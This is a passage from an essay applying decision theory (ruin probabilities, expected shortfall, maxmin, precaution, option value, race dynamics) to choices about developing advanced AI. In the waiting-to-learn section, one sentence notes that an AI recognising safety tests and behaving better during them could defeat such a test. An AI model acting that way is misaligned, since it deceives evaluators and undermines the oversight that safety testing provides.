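| 1 in 1 million | 82 | about 5 million |

The two insurers have the same expected claims and charge the same premiums. Reducing risk a hundredfold takes about 50% more capital with a thin tail, but 100 times the capital with a fat tail. If the fat tail's exponent were 1 or below, as the estimates for cyber losses suggest, no premium would be enough unless losses had an upper limit.

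Claims that arrive in clusters can make ruin more likely even if the individual claims are thin-tailed. In *Asymptotics of Ruin Probabilities in a Subordinated Cramér-Lundberg Model*, Klinge and Schmeck (2026) randomly change the timing of an insurer's claims while keeping the expected total the same. Time in their model can jump forward, and all the claims from the skipped period then arrive together, as when a hailstorm damages many cars. They prove that, when capital is large, this always makes ruin more likely for thin-tailed claims, and they show that it usually does for fat-tailed ones.

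In one of their examples, 90% of expected claims arrive separately and 10% arrive in clusters whose sizes have a fat tail with an exponent of 1.5. With the same premiums as above, their formula implies that the insurer needs capital of about 370,000 times the average claim to keep its chance of ruin at 1 in 10,000, compared with 54 times without clustering. An insurer whose customers share an AI model could have a similar problem.

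The theory depends on knowing the tail, which the insurer must estimate from past claims. It also treats ruin as the end of one company. Real insurers can sometimes recover, and Klinge and Schmeck mention models that count a company as ruined only if its capital stays negative for long enough. When an insurer does fail, a rival or the state can take over its customers. For a catastrophe that society could survive, capital has rough equivalents, such as food stocks, spare power stations and people who know how to run things without AI. These lower the chance that a catastrophe becomes permanent. No reserve can serve as u for an event that kills everyone.

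### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks hold positions that they can sell within days, so they tend to measure risk over short periods. The value at risk at a confidence level of 97.5% is the smallest loss l for which

P(loss > l) ≤ 2.5%

Value-at-risk at the 97.5% level is the loss that a bank will exceed no more than 2.5% of the time. The bank J.P. Morgan popularised the measure in the 1990s, and from 1996 international rules let banks use their own value-at-risk models to set capital against trading losses.

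Value at risk depends only on where the worst 2.5% of outcomes begins, not on how bad those outcomes are. Under the fast policy, the chance of ruin in a year is 1%, so ruin falls entirely within the worst 2.5%. The policy's value at risk is a 10% gain, which makes it look like the safest of the three. A value-at-risk limit gives traders a reason to look for bets like this, which win nearly every year and occasionally lose everything.

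Raising the confidence level helps only if the chance of ruin is above the new cut-off. European insurers must hold enough capital to cover their losses in all but the worst year in 200, which is a one-year value at risk at 99.5%. At that level, value at risk is a total loss for fast but still a 4% gain for slow, which has a 0.1% chance of ruin. An insurer that only just met the standard every year would have a 22% chance of failing within 50 years, which may be tolerable for one insurer among hundreds.

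Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. Under fast, these cases consist of the 1% chance of losing everything and a further 1.5% in which wealth grows by 10%, so

(1% × 100% − 1.5% × 10%)/2.5% = 34%

The same calculation gives a loss of 0.16% for slow and a gain of 1% for stop.

In 1999 Philippe Artzner and three other mathematicians listed properties that a sensible measure of risk should have, and called a measure coherent if it had them all. One property is that combining two portfolios should never create more risk than the two have separately. Value at risk can fail this test. Suppose two independent loans each have a 2% chance of losing $100. At 97.5%, the value at risk of each loan is zero. But the chance that at least one defaults is 3.96%, so the value at risk of the pair is $100. A bank could therefore appear to reduce its risk by splitting the loans between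 two departments. The expected shortfall is $80 for each loan and about $102 for the pair, so diversification lowers the measured risk, as it should.

After the losses of 2008, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, decided to replace value at risk at 99% with expected shortfall at 97.5% in the capital rules for trading. For a bell curve, the two measures are almost the same, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations, so the change matters mainly when tails are fat. In a power-law tail with exponent α, expected shortfall is α/(α − 1) times the value at risk at the same confidence level. This ratio is 1.5 for an exponent of 3, the usual figure for shares, and 11 for an exponent of 1.1.

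Expected shortfall is harder to check against results than value at risk. A bank can test a 99% value at risk by counting the days when losses exceed it, which should be about 2.5 out of 250 trading days. Testing expected shortfall also requires measuring how large the losses are on those days, and there are few such days. This is why regulators still use value at risk to test banks' models.

Neither measure works well for extinction. The 34% counts ruin as the loss of present wealth only. If ruin counted as a loss of ten times present wealth, because it also destroys the future, the expected shortfall would be 394% for fast and 36% for slow. Choosing that multiple again means deciding how bad extinction is. A longer horizon doesn't help either. Over 50 years, the chance of ruin is 39% under fast and 4.9% under slow. Both chances are above 2.5%, so both measures show a total loss for both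 policies.

### Rules for irreversible failure

Most of these rules treat survival as a constraint on pursuing another goal. Kirk (2026), in *Continuation—Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*, instead proposes ranking options by survival first and using payoffs only to break ties. Kirk reasons that the game no longer exists after an irreversible failure, so the modeller must invent any payoff assigned to that state. Two modellers who choose different numbers can rank the same strategies differently.

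This proposal ranks stopping above going slowly, and going slowly above going fast. Unlike the growth criterion, it distinguishes a large extinction risk from a tiny one. But under it, no amount of growth could compensate for a one-in-a-trillion increase in risk, so it would be a poor guide to nearly any real choice.

Kirk's main version also compares survival chances period by period, starting with the first. A policy that is certain to survive this year and certain to fail next year would therefore rank above one with a one-in-a-million risk this year and none afterwards. Kirk allows other summaries of survival, and one of them, the chance of never failing, would correct this. But if fast and slow continued forever, both would have zero chance of never failing, so they would tie.

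Kirk claims that any ranking of strategies that meets three conditions must put survival first. The ranking can't depend on payoffs after failure. It must rank strategies equally if they lead to the same surviving histories. Among strategies with the same survival chances, it must agree with expected utility. Taken literally, the second condition ranks a 60% chance of lasting forever equal to a 98% chance if the surviving histories are alike, which contradicts Kirk's own ranking.

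Kirk's proof suggests that this condition is meant only for strategies with equal chances of survival. If so, a much simpler rule meets all three conditions: multiply the chance of survival by the expected payoff given survival. Applied to final wealth over 50 years, this rule is the same as expected value and gives 71 for fast, 6.8 for slow and 1.6 for stop. So the conditions don't force anyone to put survival first. Kirk acknowledges that utility functions with a ceiling and threshold rules are coherent alternatives, because they drop other requirements that Kirk considers natural.

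*Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) gives a more modest result. It keeps the ordinary goal of maximising expected total reward but adds catastrophic states that the agent can't leave. The best behaviour then resembles loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The delivery robot's safe route is a simple example, though this caution disappears if the survivors' gains compound quickly enough, as they do under fast.

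The survival floor is the only rule in the table that selects slow, and it depends on probabilities that nobody has for AI. If the yearly chance of ruin under slow were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the chance of surviving 50 years would be 90%, and the floor would rule slow out. By the rule of three, showing that the yearly risk is no higher than 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without ruin. A society that can't wait that long needs either another way to estimate the risk or a rule for choosing when the probabilities are unknown.

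## How should one decide when the probabilities are unknown?

Economists call this problem Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished it from risk, where we can measure the probabilities. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, defines it as a situation in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. In an example he borrows from the political theorist Jon Elster, a political scientist could probably be persuaded to name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would base a decision on that number.

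Sunstein also describes a milder form, bounded uncertainty, in which we know the range a probability falls in but nothing about where in that range it lies.

### When the estimates may be ten times wrong

Suppose the society choosing between the fast, slow and stop policies is sure of the growth rates but knows each yearly risk of ruin only to within a factor of ten. The risk is between 0.1% and 10% under fast and between 0.01% and 1% under slow. The table gives expected wealth after 50 years, as a multiple of starting wealth, if both risk estimates are wrong in the same direction.

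| Policy | Risk a tenth of the estimate | Risk as estimated | Risk ten times the estimate | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 112 | 71 | 0.6 | 3.7 |
| Slow | 7.1 | 6.8 | 4.3 | 105 |
| Stop | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 110 |

One cautious rule is to choose the policy with the highest expected value in its worst case. That policy is slow, at 4.3.

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage suggested a different rule, minimising the largest regret. Regret is the gap between what a policy yields and what the best policy would have yielded in the same circumstances. If the risks are high, fast yields 0.6 when slow would have yielded 4.3, a regret of 3.7. If the risks are low, slow yields 7.1 when fast would have yielded 112, a regret of 105. So the rule selects fast.

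Under the worst-case rule, the 112 has no effect, because only each policy's lowest figure matters. Under the regret rule, it counts in full, but near-certain extinction counts as a loss of only 3.7, because no policy would have made the society very rich if the risks were high.

The two rules disagreed only because we valued a society 117 times as rich as today's at 117 times as much. With Jones's formula at γ = 2, a year of life is worth 6.99 to someone 117 times as rich as today and 6.4 to someone 1.6 times as rich. If we value the fiftieth year this way, stop has both the best worst case (6.4, against 4.2 for slow and 0.04 for fast) and the smallest regret (0.4, against 2.2 and 6.4). Uncertainty about the risks still affects the choice, since at the estimated risks slow would be slightly ahead of stop, at 6.5 against 6.4.

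Another weakness of the regret rule is that adding a policy can change the choice among the existing ones, even if the new policy is not chosen. Suppose a fourth policy multiplies wealth by 110 if the risks are ten times the estimate and leaves it unchanged otherwise. With wealth at face value, the largest regrets become 109 for fast, 106 for slow, 110 for stop and 111 for the new policy, so the choice switches from fast to slow.

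People who know nothing about the probabilities sometimes treat them all as equal, which philosophers call the principle of insufficient reason. Sunstein calls it essentially arbitrary, and the example supports him because the result depends on which possibilities are treated as equally likely. The expected value of fast is 61 if the three columns are equally likely, but 22 if every risk between 0.1% and 10% a year is equally likely, because most of that range is well above the estimate of 1%.

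Some comparisons don't need a decision rule. Slow beats stop in every column, and would until its yearly risk reached about 2.9%, or 29 times the estimate. Sunstein recommends looking for such cases first, a step he calls breakeven analysis. For example, if a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* makes the same distinction formally. Preferring one option to another is objectively rational if the first option's expected utility is at least as high as the second's under every probability we consider, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected utility is at least as high as the second's lowest. With wealth at face value, preferring slow to stop is rational in both senses, but preferring slow to fast is rational only in the subjective sense.

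### Maxmin expected utility

The worst-case rule has a mathematical foundation much like the one that von Neumann and Morgenstern gave expected utility. *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) starts from an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961. Urn A contains 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn B contains 100 balls, all red or black, in unknown proportions. People can win $100 by guessing the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Most don't care which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on urn A.

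No single probability can explain preferring urn A for both bets. The person would have to think red and black each have less than a 50% chance in urn B, but the two chances must add up to 100%.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that people consider a whole set of probabilities, C, and value an option f at its lowest expected utility over that set:

V(f) = the minimum, over all P in C, of the expected utility of f under P

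Someone who thinks urn B could hold anywhere from 40 to 60 red balls values either bet on it as a 40% chance of $100, and so prefers urn A. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if they had a utility function and a set of possible probabilities, and judged each option by its lowest expected utility across that set. One condition, uncertainty aversion, is that a person who likes two options equally must like a random mixture of them at least as much. Tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on in urn B gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so the mixture removes the uncertainty about the chance of winning.

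The rule's recommendation depends heavily on C. If C includes every possible probability, the rule becomes maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin recommends stop however small the risk of ruin, because ruin is possible under the other two policies. If C contains a single probability, the rule becomes ordinary expected utility. The theorem shows that each person has such a set, but not which set they ought to have, so a wide C could reflect poor evidence or a timid character.

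### Choosing the set from data

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent base the set on evidence, using a method they adapted from robust control. This branch of engineering designs controllers to work even if the engineer's model of the machine is somewhat wrong. In their *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, the decision-maker has a best-guess model, distrusts it, and wants a decision that works well for all the models close to the best guess.

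To decide how near is near enough, they ask how easily the available data could tell two models apart. Suppose the best guess is that consumption grows by 0.495% a quarter on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and a more pessimistic model has a lower average. A statistician receives data from one of the two models, each equally likely, and has to say which. The detection error probability is the chance that the statistician gets it wrong:

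p = Φ(−w√T/2)

where w is the gap between the two averages in standard deviations, T is the number of observations, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x. If p is near 50%, the data can hardly distinguish the models, so it is reasonable to worry about the pessimistic one. If p is near zero, the worry is hard to justify. With 235 quarters of American data, a p of 10% corresponds to a pessimistic average of 0.41% a quarter.

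Hansen and Sargent's main evidence that people worry in this way comes from share prices. The extra return on American shares is too high for standard models to explain with ordinary values of γ. QuantEcon's online lecture *Doubts or Variability?* describes how, in 2000, Thomas Tallarini could fit the returns only by setting γ to about 50, or about 75 if consumption tends to return to a steady trend. Robert Lucas objected that nobody finds values this high in people's choices of insurance deductibles or investments.

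*Doubts or Variability?* (Barillas, Hansen and Sargent, 2009) showed that high values of γ could measure doubt about the growth model instead of risk aversion. A person with logarithmic utility (γ = 1) who distrusts the model makes the same choices as someone with a far higher γ who trusts it completely. In QuantEcon's calculations, a detection error probability of 10% is equivalent to a γ of about 34. The γ values of 50 and 75 reflect almost the same degree of doubt, which is a good reason to think that doubt is the better measure.

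A 10% detection error probability accounts for only about two-thirds of the observed reward for risk. Explaining all of it takes a probability of about 3%, so investors would have to fear a model that a statistician could usually rule out. Barro's rare disasters also explain the extra return, with a risk aversion (γ) of 4 and investors who don't doubt their model. Share prices alone can't show which account is right.

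Later work links doubt about probabilities to economic regimes. In *Ambiguity and the historical equity premium* (2018), the uncertainty comes from temporary changes in the distribution of growth over the business cycle. In *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Prices when Beliefs are Tenuous*, Hansen and Sargent (2020) describe investors who fear that bad times will last and good times won't. This fear makes the price of uncertainty vary over time.

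Applied to AI, the method rules out almost no models. A statistician with five years of data who had to tell whether the yearly risk of catastrophe was 0.1% or 1% would do best to answer 0.1% unless a catastrophe had occurred, and would be wrong 48% of the time. If the choice were between 0.1% and 10%, the error rate would still be 30%. So a society that kept every model with a detection error probability of at least 10% couldn't rule out a 10% yearly risk under slow. Stop is better than slow once the yearly risk under slow exceeds 2.9%, so the worst-case rule would select stop. To justify slow under this rule, the society would need other evidence, such as safety tests or near misses, that put the risk below 2.9%.

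### The precautionary principle

Taleb and colleagues would do without the set of probabilities. Under their version of the precautionary principle, nobody should take an action suspected of risking severe harm to the whole public unless its safety is nearly certain, and its supporters must supply the proof. They apply the rule only to harm that can spread through an entire system and cause irreversible ruin. They therefore wanted severe limits on genetically modified crops but not on nuclear power, whose possible damage they thought more limited and better understood. Sunstein, writing about a decade later, thinks the crop example already looks badly out of date and treats it as a warning about applying such arguments.

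Taleb and colleagues argue that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite and any probability of it above zero outweighs any finite gain. But the loss is infinite only if humanity would otherwise have had an infinite future. If a constant 0.1% yearly risk would remain anyway, the expected future is 1,000 years long, so the loss is huge but finite. Their own claim that small repeated risks eventually end in ruin makes an infinite future hard to assume.

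If extinction counts as infinite harm, we also can't compare dangerous options, because every policy with any chance of extinction has the same infinite expected loss. The growth criterion produced the same kind of tie.

Sunstein (2003) made the best-known objection of this kind in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, where he called the strong form of the principle "literally paralyzing" because every choice, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Taleb and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that we can treat the risks of leaving nature alone as practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations every day for over three billion years.

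That answer doesn't apply to AI, because a world without advanced AI still has nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1-in-6 chance of existential catastrophe over a century. Ord attributes about 10 percentage points of that to unaligned AI, so on his numbers a world that never built advanced AI would still face a risk of about 7%. It is unclear whether AI would raise or lower that remaining risk, but a strict precautionary principle would forbid both building AI and not building it.

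### When maximin is reasonable

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower principle, which Sunstein discusses. In Gardiner's example, option A leads to either winning $100 or getting shot, and option B to either winning $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the probabilities, B seems clearly better. Gardiner took from John Rawls three conditions that make the cautious option better: people can't assign reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what that option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic.

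Sunstein raises four objections to maximin. The one he considers weakest is that the argument for it is almost trivial. If people cared little about the gains they would give up, maximin would be obviously right, like paying $1 to remove a catastrophic risk. In real disputes, the cautious option usually means giving up a lot, and he expects that eliminating the worst cases from AI would sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

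This disagreement is partly about γ. At γ = 2, becoming 117 times as rich is worth only about 9% more per year of life than becoming 1.6 times as rich, so Rawls's condition nearly holds, and stopping did best under both rules. At γ = 0, where every dollar counts equally, the condition fails badly. It also fails if AI would greatly lengthen lives, since longer lives added far more value than wealth did in Jones's model.

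The legal scholar Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that AI is a prime case for maximin and that governments shouldn't wait for precise figures before regulating. He relies on a survey in which, he writes, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. In the survey that Leigh cites, the median was only 5% under some wordings of the question, so the claim doesn't hold for all of them. But Tokson's argument doesn't need most experts to say 10%, since a few per cent would easily pass Gardiner's test of realism.

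Tokson's proposals are also much milder than strict maximin, which would mean stopping AI development. He calls SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on AI developers, a small step in the right direction. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, notes that interest groups on one side of the AI debate have a principle favouring precaution, and those on the other a principle favouring innovation.

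### Waiting to learn

Instead of building a dangerous technology or giving it up, one can usually wait. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year, showed that the option to wait has a value of its own if a decision is irreversible and new information may arrive. They were concerned with land, where a government that preserves a forest this year can still clear it later, but can't reverse the decision once the forest is cleared.

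The same reasoning applies to a powerful AI. Suppose the future is worth 100 without it, 150 with it if it is safe, and 0 if it kills everyone. Suppose also that there is an 80% chance that it is safe. Building it now has an expected value of 0.8 × 150 = 120, so a society that compares only "build" with "never build" will build.

Now suppose the society can wait ten years, which costs 5 in lost benefits if it builds in the end, and that research during those years will reveal whether the AI is safe. If it is safe, the society builds it and gets 145. If not, the society doesn't build it and keeps 100. The expected value of waiting is therefore

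0.8 × 145 + 0.2 × 100 = 136

This beats building now by 16, even though the society compares options only by expected value. Waiting would be worthwhile even if the delay reduced the AI's benefit by as much as 25, which is half the total.

If the society learns nothing in the ten years, it will still face the same 80% chance. It will then build, for an expected value of 0.8 × 145 = 116, which is less than it would have had by building at once. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes the general point that delay has no benefit if nobody can resolve the ignorance.

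Most research would fall between these extremes. Suppose the ten years produce a test that never flags a safe AI as dangerous and catches some share of the dangerous ones. The society breaks even if the test catches one dangerous AI in five. That is not a demanding standard, but a system that recognises tests and behaves better in them could defeat the test.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same idea to business investment in the 1990s. A company that builds a factory gives up the chance to see how the market develops first, so it should count the value of that chance as part of the factory's cost. In the AI example, building now is worth 20 more than never building, but it uses up an option to wait that is worth 36. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) shows that Arrow and Fisher's measure and Dixit and Pindyck's differ. In this example,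 Arrow and Fisher's corresponds to the value of the learning alone (136 − 116 = 20), and Dixit and Pindyck's corresponds to the net advantage of waiting (136 − 120 = 16).

Option value can be smaller than the theory suggests. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions, such as how much the forests were worth to the rest of the world.

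Delay can also do irreversible harm. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where waiting avoids spending money that might prove wasted but allows warming that nobody can reverse. Suppose the AI would have prevented a different disaster, such as an engineered pandemic, that might happen during the ten-year wait. If that disaster would also end everything, waiting is better only if its probability is below about 12%. American guidance for regulators, in force until 2023, suggested deferring a decision when data were lacking, but also warned that delay has costs. As Sunstein observes, the lack of information that makes waiting attractive also makes its costs hard to calculate.

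### When a rival may build first

So far one decision-maker has controlled the timing. Now suppose two developers could each build the AI. Each values the future at 150 if it builds a safe AI first, at 100 if the other does, and at 0 if the AI kills everyone. If both build at the same time, each has an even chance of being first. Waiting reduces the winner's 150 to 145, as before. The table shows the expected value for one developer.

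| | The other waits | The other builds now |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 118 | 80 |
| Build now | 120 | 100 |

For a developer with no rival, waiting was worth 16 more than building. Against a rival who waits, waiting is worth 2 less than building, because the developer may lose the race later. Against a rival who builds now, it is worth 20 less, because the developer bears the same risk of extinction and has no chance of winning. So each developer does better by building now, whatever the rival does. Both then get 100 instead of the 118 they would get if both waited, and the chance of extinction rises from zero to 20%.

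Neither developer is reckless or misinformed, and both give full weight to their own extinction. Leigh describes incentives that would make matters worse. Companies collect much of the profit from a more capable system but bear only a fraction of the harm it might do. Safety also benefits everyone, so each country has a reason to leave the expense to the others. Leigh argues that uncertainty should increase spending on prevention, because nobody can learn from a terminal failure and try again, but these incentives reduce it.

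The result depends on how much the developers stand to lose by coming second. If the developer that came second valued the future at 110 instead of 100, waiting would be worth 122 against a rival that also waits, and building now would be worth 120. Each developer would then prefer to wait if it were confident that the other was waiting too. If it thought the other was building, it would still do better to build, which would be worth 104, compared with 88 for waiting.
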